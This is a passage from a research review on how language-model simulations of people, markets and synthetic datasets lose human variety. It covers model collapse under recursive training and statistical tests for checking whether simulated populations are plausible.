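When people copy one another, the outcome is even more sensitive to individual differences. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, refer to the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978. In a simple version, 100 people each join a protest once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If a simulation has the right average threshold, 49.5, but halves everyone's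 distance from it, the lowest threshold rises from 0 to about 25 and nobody starts the protest.

Some collective patterns need much less variety. Wu and colleagues point out that in Thomas Schelling's model of housing, neighbourhoods become segregated even if everyone has the same preferences. Researchers therefore have to ask whether the pattern they are studying depends on individual differences. They often don't check whether their simulated people differ enough. Of 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their results with a human benchmark. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variance, and most of those nine found less variance than in people.

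Adding more simulated people doesn't remove errors they share. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced language models with simple formulas fitted to the models' decisions, then made the simulated people misread an economic signal. When each person's misreading was independent and the response to the signal was close to linear, the errors averaged out as the population grew. When everyone in a community shared the same misreading, only adding more communities helped. The errors of 10,000 people in five such communities average out no better than five independent errors.

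### Markets of model traders

Experimental markets allow a direct comparison with people, who often drive prices far above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had traders buy and sell shares that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, they bought back each share for 14, which is also its fundamental value (0.7 divided by 0.05). They ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, with 20 copies of the model trading in each market.

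The price typically differed from the fundamental value by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 with GPT-3.5, the least accurate model. The average price in the human markets typically differed by about 21. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value before recovering, but both swings were much smaller than those in the human markets. The model traders also varied less in strategy than people did, partly because every copy received the same prompt. When the researchers put four copies of each model into the same market, one of three runs produced a noticeable bubble, though with a lower peak than in human markets.

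These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a broader test found no general tendency towards calm. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six participants forecast a price for 50 periods. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The fundamental value is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared error produces a price that nearly matches the forecast. If the errors in the six forecasts are independent, much of the error cancels out in the average.

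In markets made up of six copies of one model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three models kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven did neither, and most of their copies made biased forecasts. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. The two experiments differ in design as well as in models, because Henning and colleagues' traders knew that they would receive 14 per share at the end, which anchored the price.

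Fourteen of the 15 models either always or never produced a bubble. Copies of the same model usually made different forecasts, but these differences did not change the outcome from run to run. Saxena and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found similar results at other temperatures. To get varied outcomes, they had to combine models that forecast in different ways. A market with six different models produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six did so on their own. A single run of that market would therefore have been a poor guide to the others. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 calm periods, so the first half of a run would also have been a poor guide to the second.

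The models also changed their behaviour in response to one another. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among its own copies, but when placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that produces bubbles, it soon began to predict their forecasts. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and it dampened the swings. Testing each model alone would not have revealed either effect.

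### The market rule matters too

The same traders can produce calm or volatile markets, depending on how strongly their orders move the price. In *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 investors run by GPT-4o traded on a simulated stock market and exchanged posts. The study reports that their interaction produced bubbles and recessions. Itkin asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o for similar trading decisions and fitted a simple trader to those decisions. This trader followed trends, copied others and tended to sell at a profit.

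Itkin then placed many such traders in a minimal market and varied the price impact, which is how far the price moves when buyers outnumber sellers. At moderate impact, returns were close to normally distributed. Their excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution, was about zero. At higher impact, excess kurtosis rose above 7, so extreme price movements became much more common.

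A simplified calculation shows why the change can be so large. Suppose a 1% rise in price leads trend-followers to buy enough to raise it by another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total rise is 2%. If each rise is instead 0.9 times the one before, the total is 10%, and if the ratio is 1 or more, the price rises without limit. This ratio depends on both the traders' response and the price impact, so we can't predict how volatile the market will be from data about the traders alone. Itkin did not estimate the price impact from a real market, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two results is more realistic.

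### Larger groups can have fewer outcomes

A larger group of interacting models can make every run of a simulation end the same way, even though a larger sample usually gives a better picture of a population. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model meet in random pairs and choose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of its last five meetings. To simulate large groups, the researchers extracted the model's probabilities of choosing each word given every possible record, then drew the choices from those probabilities.

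With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", a single copy had almost no preference. The share of groups that settled on "African" nevertheless rose steadily with their size:

| Copies in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group. In a large group, these cancel out, and a slight tendency in how the model responds to past meetings pushes every run in the same direction. The outcome doesn't always match what single copies of the model prefer. Single copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

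The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In two cases, large groups of Llama copies failed to agree. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and any copy could meet any other, so the thresholds may not apply to mixed groups or realistic social networks. But the study shows that random draws for each individual don't guarantee varied outcomes for the group. If a simulation of 1,000 copies gives the same result every time it is run, that result may be a quirk of the model.

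### When a model continues from its own predictions

A simulation of several steps also has to use its own output as the next input. Itkin gives a standard bound for the resulting error. If each step adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies any existing error by at most *L*, the error after *T* steps is at most

*ε* (*L*<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / (*L* − 1)

The same small error per step can be harmless in one simulation and ruin another, depending on *L*. If *L* is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2*ε*, because old errors fade quickly. If *L* is 1.5, the bound after ten steps is about 113*ε*.

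*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect in Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out simultaneously. Models predicted the next board five times in a row. In one version, they received the true board before each prediction, and in the other they received their own previous prediction. The scores below show how well the fifth predicted board matched the real one, unit by unit, with 100 for a perfect match. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on records of real games but only prompted the GPT-6 models.

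| Model | All players' orders known: true board | All players' orders known: own predictions | One player's orders known: true board | One player's orders known: own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |

Continuing from its own predictions lowered Qwen's score only slightly when it was given everyone's orders, but by 31 points when it was given only one player's. It had learned the rules well but could not predict what the other players would do. The scores of about 86 are modest, because predicting that nothing moves already scores 81.5 for a single step.

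Predicting the end point directly can avoid some of this accumulation. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, the fine-tuned models forecast the direction of a price over 24 hours more accurately in one step than hour by hour. The prompted GPT-6 models did better hour by hour, but in that version they also received each hour's real trading activity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps. Prompted models also overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, and more so over longer periods. This resembles the quiet story at the start of the section, except that here the error was already in the probabilities.

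Errors in predicting what other people will do can make a bad plan look good. Ni and colleagues had a player choose between candidate orders using the board a model predicted for each. Considering more candidates raised the predicted gain, but the real gain hardly changed when the model didn't know the other players' orders. The player was probably choosing the orders whose results the model overestimated most.

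Ni and colleagues recommend planning with a distribution over the other players' actions instead of a single prediction. If a model's best guess about each of six opponents has an independent 70% chance of being right, all six guesses are right only 12% of the time, so a plan that depends on that combination will usually face a different one. Sampling many combinations would show how often the plan works, if the model's probabilities are accurate. Even without sampling, asking GPT-6-Sol to predict both the other players' behaviour and the next board raised its share of completely correct boards from 7.5% to 11.9%.

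## Synthetic datasets and what happens when models train on them

Developers usually build a synthetic dataset by sending a model many similar requests. A program collects a few records from each reply, discards the faulty ones and stops when it has enough. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, imitated an American health survey this way. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 records per request, each with answers to 14 questions, until each model had produced 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi. Larger requests led to truncated or malformed replies.

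A program then checked every answer against the survey's list of valid codes and dropped any record with an invalid answer. The remaining records had an almost perfect balance of men and women. But Gemini gave too many people insurance through an employer, GPT-4.1 gave too many people Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and both produced too few uninsured people.

Checking records one at a time could not have caught this imbalance, because a person with insurance from an employer is plausible. Such a check ignores the rest of the dataset, so 1,000 copies of one valid record would all pass. The model can't correct the balance either, unless the program gives it information about what earlier replies contained.

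A strict filter can make the dataset less varied. Suppose 1% of the generated records describe unusual people, and the filter wrongly rejects 30% of those but only 2% of the others. Unusual people then make up only about 0.7% of the records that pass.

### One name for a fifth of the characters

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examines 44,782 stories that 20 model variants wrote in four languages. Each story was based on five pictograms. Of the 88,919 characters in the stories, 57,878 had a proper name. When the models chose names freely, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average, and two characters picked at random had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name.

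In the French stories, 16.6% of the named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register. Two characters picked at random would both be called Leo in about 1 of 36 pairs, compared with about 1 of 20,000 for people picked from the register. Novelists don't have to follow birth registers, but a gap this large shows that the models used little of the available range of names.

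Leo is a good name in any one story. The repetition appears only when someone counts names across stories, so countermeasures that work on one story at a time have trouble preventing it. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from other names that the models began to overuse. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The models also invented more names, so the share of English-language characters with a name from the American register fell from 52% to 20%.

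The best method kept a running count of names across all of a model's stories and rejected any that had become too common. It reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the share of real names much closer to the original level, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for repetition on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write a prompt for each combination, so that no single wording could explain the results. Sixteen open-weight models then wrote 1,130,888 poems in response.

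The word "light" appears in more than 40% of each model's poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs account for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In 1,442 published poems by people, the figure is about 12%, although the comparison is rough because that collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and topics.

The models still produced rare rhymes. Even by the strictest count, each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. But a small dataset would contain few of the rare ones. A rhyme that occurs in 1 of 10,000 poems appears about 113 times in the full collection, while a set of 500 poems has only a 5% chance of containing it.

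Models also differ in which words they repeat. "Plea" appears in 26% to 53% of the poems by the Gemma 3 models, but in at most 2% of any other model's poems. A list of overused words made for one model can therefore miss words that another model overuses.

### Personas with the right totals and the wrong combinations

The demographics of a synthetic population can be checked against official statistics. In April 2026, the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million fictional Korean adults. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, divided them into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared each cell's share with official statistics. They then calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For any group made up of these cells, the share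 in the dataset can differ from the official share by at most this distance.

The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the population register of April 2026, but only 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Even a random sample of a million people from the register would differ from it by about 0.5 points on average. The choice of reference matters because the population changed enough to move the register by 1.6 points in the 15 months to April 2026.

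A separate statistical model set the demographic details, and the language model Gemma 4 31B only wrote the descriptions, so this good result doesn't show that language models reproduce populations well.

The same dataset does much worse on combinations that its designers did not model. Its documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a person's occupation independently. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the results with Korean statistics:

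| Group | What the share measures | Personas | Official reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | On active military duty | 1.1% (ages 19–25) | 26–29% (ages 19–22) |
| Plant and machine operators | Women | 29% | 10% |
| Managers | Women | 40% | 19% |
| Education graduates | In professional jobs | 40% | 83% |

The last row compares personas of all ages with a 2018 survey of graduates, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap grew when Bae looked only at personas aged 23 to 26 with a four-year degree. The military figures show most clearly why reading individual records doesn't reveal the problem. A single 21-year-old Korean man who is not in the army is unremarkable, but South Korea has conscription, so a dataset in which almost no men of that age are serving is implausible.

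### How rare cases disappear over generations

Other models may train on such datasets, and their output may train further models. Rare cases can disappear in this process even if every model samples its answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned.

1. Someone collects 1,000 real records. A case with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is absent from this sample with a chance of 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%.
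2. A model learns the frequencies in the sample perfectly. If the case is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero. If it happens to occur twice, the model gives it 2 in 1,000.
3. The model generates 1,000 new records, and the next model trains only on those. The case can drop out again at this step, and once it has gone it can't return.

The average frequency of the case stays at 1 in 1,000, because lucky increases balance the losses. But fewer and fewer different cases share that total. If the real population contains 500 different cases, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the expected numbers that remain are:

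| Samples drawn so far | Rare cases still present, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 316 |
| 2 | 234 |
| 5 | 134 |
| 10 | 79 |

More common cases last much longer. A case with a frequency of 1 in 100 is missing from the first sample only about once in 23,000 tries. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a simple model stops producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

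Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" for this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They describe a series of models that first loses the tails of the distribution and later converges on outputs with very little variation. Finite samples are the main cause, but errors also arise when a model can't represent the true distribution or when training doesn't find the best fit.

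Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Performance fell, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. They generated the text with beam search, which favours probable sequences, so the decoding method may explain part of the shift toward probable text.

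### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

In that experiment, most or all of the original data was discarded after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep all the earlier data and add each generation's output to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it.

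They also proved a limit for a simple linear model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of squared error as the first. If the data accumulate, the batch added in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its random errors shift the result by 1/*i* as much and add only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. A third option replaces all the data but generates a larger set each time, which adds 1/*i* per generation. With the first generation's error as the unit, the approximate totals are:

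| Treatment of the data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with a growing synthetic set | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A larger synthetic set slows the damage, but only keeping the earlier data, including the real records, stops it from growing without limit.

However, limiting average error does not protect rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

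Counting the images in each category can also miss a loss within a category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing for six rounds, mixing fresh real images with the previous model's output, some of it deliberately disturbed. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had scattered the typical bags and pushed images of other items across the classifier's boundary, so that they were counted as bags.

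### How much real data is enough

Real and generated text are hard to tell apart on the web, so developers may not be able to keep them separate. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, therefore assume that nobody can distinguish them. In each generation, a new batch containing some fresh real data joins everything collected so far, and a model estimates the mean and covariance of a normal distribution from the whole pool. The estimates approach the truth if, and only if, the following sum over all generations grows without limit:

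Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Any constant real share, even 1%, is enough for the estimates to recover fully, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the real share also shrinks like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the sum becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, so the estimates never fully recover.

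Recovery can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, as it would with purely real data. If 90% is synthetic, it takes about 32 times as much. A normal distribution also has no separate rare groups, so the proof doesn't show that young conscripts or people without insurance would remain represented in a more realistic dataset.

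This result requires a constant supply of new real data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) examines simple text models that start from one fixed body of human writing. In these models, the share of text that each generation replaces affects how quickly rare words disappear, but not where the process ends. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that the quality of the first model and changes in the size of the training set also matter.

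Researchers still disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more than earlier work implied, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped.

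Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, because developers keep their existing data and add to it with each generation of models. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But Schaeffer and colleagues do regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. This kind of damage matters most to anyone who wants to describe a population.

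### When a narrow dataset does no harm

The children's stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment came from TinyStories, a deliberately narrow synthetic dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its 470 million tokens at a kindergarten reading level. This simplicity lets models with fewer than 10 million parameters learn to write coherent English sentences. The narrowness would be a problem only if someone used the stories to study what people write.

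A narrow dataset can also be enough when the goal is correct solutions. A developer who wants a model to solve programming tasks can run each generated solution and keep only those that work. One good solution per task may be enough, regardless of how often human programmers would have chosen it. Much of the lost variety may be mistakes, as Karouzos and colleagues found on a programming test.

The tasks still need to be varied. If 2% of a company's real programming tasks involve time zones and the synthetic set contains none, every synthetic solution can pass its test while the trained model fails on that 2%. Checkable answers may not prevent collapse over generations either. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a study of code models that train on their own output, cites a 2023 experiment with logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The share of synthetic data was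 still the main predictor of collapse in that experiment.

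## Testing whether a generated whole is plausible

Each statistical test detects only some of the errors described so far. Suppose 1,000 people rate their neighbourhood from 1 to 5, and two simulations predict their ratings. One puts too many people in the middle of the scale, and the other puts too many at the low and high ends.

| Share giving each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
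| Real people | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Crowded middle | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Two camps | 5% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The average rating is 3 in every row, so both simulations pass a test of the mean. They do worse on other tests:

| Test | Perfect result | Crowded middle | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
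| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share giving a 1 or a 5 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Collision ratio | 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

### The distribution of one answer

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one for their digital twins. This ratio detects the crowded middle, but the two camps pass, even though only 10% of them give the most common real answer.

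The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance covers the whole marginal distribution. It compares the share of real and simulated answers at or below each point on the scale, and takes the largest gap. In the crowded middle simulation, 10% of answers are a 1 or a 2, compared with 30% of real answers. This is the largest gap, so the distance is 0.20. The Wasserstein distance from the noodle experiment, which measures the average change needed per answer, also reflects how far off the answers are. If a simulation turned every real 5 (10% of answers) into a 4, both distances would be 0.1. If it turned every 5 into a 1, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.4, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would stay at 0.1.

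Researchers often report only whether the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is too large to be due to chance, which depends heavily on sample size. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated answers, the usual threshold is about 0.06, but with a million of each it is about 0.002, so the simulated answers could fail the test because of a harmless difference.

The differences can also be serious. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) created a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area. GPT-4.1 received each person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered these predictions before the survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. The simulated and real distributions of answers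 differed significantly for 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the simulated respondents reported walking "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the real ones.

The same simulation was much better at ranking the questions by their average answer. This ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one and could help a researcher avoid questions that nearly everyone answers at one end of the scale. The simulation's ranking by variance had a correlation of only 0.31, so it was a poor guide to which questions divide people. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which probably explains part of the missing variety.

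### The collision ratio

Names, cities and stories have no natural order, so a standard deviation makes no sense for them. Skobelev and colleagues instead compute the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If the answers have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on in the target population, and *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on in the model, then

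collision ratio = (*q*<sub>1</sub>² + *q*<sub>2</sub>² + …) / (*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

The ratio compares the chance that two model answers match with the chance that two real answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat too often, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. Suppose the true probabilities of three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that two real answers match is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. For two model answers it is about 0.65, so the ratio is about 1.4. The effective number of equally likely answers, which is 1 divided by the chance of a match, falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

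Skobelev and colleagues found that three of four small models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions before fine-tuning. For longer outputs, such as programs, the researchers replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the model favours the right answers. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would get a perfect score in this example, even though it gives the rarest answer most often.

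### Tails and sample size

Tests of a whole distribution can miss errors in its tail. Among the 1,000 drivers described earlier, 20 drove more than 60,000 kilometres in a year. If a simulation gives those 20 ordinary distances and gets everyone else right, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.06. A better test is to count how many simulated people exceed a value that a known share of real people exceed. Since 2% of the real drivers exceed 60,000 kilometres, about 20 of the simulated drivers should too, but in this simulation none do.

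Detecting rarer cases requires much larger samples. If a case has a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding none in 1,000 draws is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. This limit also matters for tests of rare harmful behaviour.

| True rate | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one case | Draws for 100 cases on average |
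|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

One case shows that the model can produce such an output, but estimating the rate to within roughly 20% takes about 100 cases. But generating more simulated people can't make up for a small real sample. In a survey of 1,000 people, the top 0.1% is one person, which is too few to check whether a simulation has the right number of such people.

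### Links between answers and differences between groups

A simulation can pass all the tests above and still combine answers wrongly, as the Korean personas did. To check this, researchers can compute the correlation between answers to each pair of questions in the real and simulated data, then average the absolute differences. Part of that average is due to chance, since even two samples of 100 real people would differ by about 0.11 per pair on unrelated questions, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.04.

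Averaging absolute differences also doesn't show whether the simulated correlations are too strong or too weak. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) checks this by calculating how much of the variation in 52 attitudes a single underlying dimension explains. Across 28 models, the personas' attitudes were substantially more strongly correlated than those of real Americans.

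Differences between groups need their own test. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers of each group, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.
- Adaptability compares the typical distance between two simulated groups with the typical distance between two real ones. Half and double the real distance both score 0.5.
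- Structure is the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances over all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0.

Suppose three equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question. Every simulation in this table has the right total of 50% yes:

| Source | Yes in groups A, B and C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30%, 50%, 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
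| No differences | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.87 | 0 | – |
| Doubled differences | 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shuffled groups | 50%, 30%, 70% | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed groups | 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

Da Silva and colleagues tested these scores on questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting answers, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure score was about 0.06. The models' answers were usually close to each group's answers, but they showed almost nothing about which groups resemble each other.

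The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. Adaptability and structure are calculated only from distances, so a simulation that reverses the groups gets the maximum score on both. Its overall score, the geometric mean of all three measures, is 0.90, compared with only 0.76 for a simulation that doubles the differences. Anyone who wants to know which group is more supportive of a policy should also check the direction of each difference.

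A classifier can detect errors that nobody thought to test for. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models play Lithuanian employees and answer 68 questions about work. For the median model, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated questionnaire could pick out the simulated one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questionnaires therefore differ, but the difference might be a habit of the models that doesn't matter for the intended use.

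Their next test shows that some of the differences matter. They trained a statistical model to predict one set of answers from others, then tested it on real people whose answers were not used in training. The model explained 28% of the variance on average when trained on real answers, but when trained on simulated answers it did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

### Asking the same person again

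Another test is to ask the same simulated people the same questions repeatedly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this 20 times for 30 personas and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between people rather than between repeats. The median for the models was 0.87, and 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a published figure of 0.78 for people. More stability isn't always better, because a persona whose answers never change is also unrealistic. Bang and colleagues found that adding randomness to each answer can cause the opposite problem of too little stability.

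Consistent answers can still be wrong. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to answer surveys as computer-security professionals and ran each survey ten times. It distinguished four kinds of agreement: between experts, between runs of one model, between different models, and between models and experts. The models answered consistently but differed systematically from the experts. One of the three comparisons used only six experts, too few to show how much such professionals normally disagree.

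### What a score should beat

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combine several tests into one score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81, which is hard to judge without knowing what other methods would score:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of 37 language models | 0.81 |
| Statistical model fitted to 163 other employees | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the 100 people simulated | 0.89 |

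Even the real answers score below 1, because the answers of 100 people never exactly match those of a larger sample. Their score is the human floor, expressed here as the highest score a simulation could realistically reach. It is slightly too high because the 100 people are also part of the 263-person sample used as the standard.

How much real people's answers differ between samples can change how we judge a simulation. Bafna and colleagues measured this difference by splitting their real respondents into random halves and comparing the halves' rankings of the questions.

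| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Correlation between two human halves | Correlation between the model and the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The model's error accounts for almost all of the shortfall on the average answer and the variance. But the human ranking for the political difference is mostly noise, so the low score there is weak evidence against the model.

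A second useful baseline ignores the conditions, as the pooled answers did when they beat every model on the number of packs in the noodle experiment. If a simulation can't beat this baseline, the way the model uses the conditions makes the results worse on that measure.

The third is a simple statistical model without a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Gaussian copula, which works in three steps:

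1. It records how often people give each answer to each question, and how strongly the answers are correlated.
2. For each simulated person, it draws one number per question from a normal distribution, with the numbers correlated like the real answers.
3. It turns each number into the answer at the same percentile. A number at the 25th percentile, for example, becomes a 2 in the neighbourhood survey.

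The copula knows nothing about what the questions mean, yet it did as well as the best language model.

An even simpler baseline is a table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with such tables and other statistical predictors. On questions about American attitudes, the best models only matched the lookup table. On questions about values in 63 countries, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

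These comparisons favour the statistical models, because the copula and the table need real answers to the questions they simulate, while the language models received none. A company that already has a few hundred real answers may have little to gain from a simulation. The language models may be most useful for new questions, where no such data exist. In the Baltimore survey, two simple baselines built from the previous year's answers ranked the new questions by their averages with correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the language model.

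### Matching the test to the use

Combined scores make it easy to rank models, but they can hide important failures. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) argues against a universal score and separates three kinds of validity: whether each answer matches the real person's, whether the overall distribution of answers is right, and whether the sample preserves the relationships a researcher wants to study.

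In a test of four language models on European attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest error for individuals, while other models sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Conventional statistical models predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions had far too little spread because best guesses vary less than real answers. More spread wasn't always better, because the average could still be wrong, or the answers could be matched to the wrong people.

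The most direct test is to make the intended decision twice, once with real data and once with simulated data. Chen and colleagues did this for a company choosing which segment of the public to target. The language models exaggerated the gaps between segments two- to fourfold, and the company would have chosen the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. An overall similarity score would not have revealed this error rate.

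### Tests that need no real data

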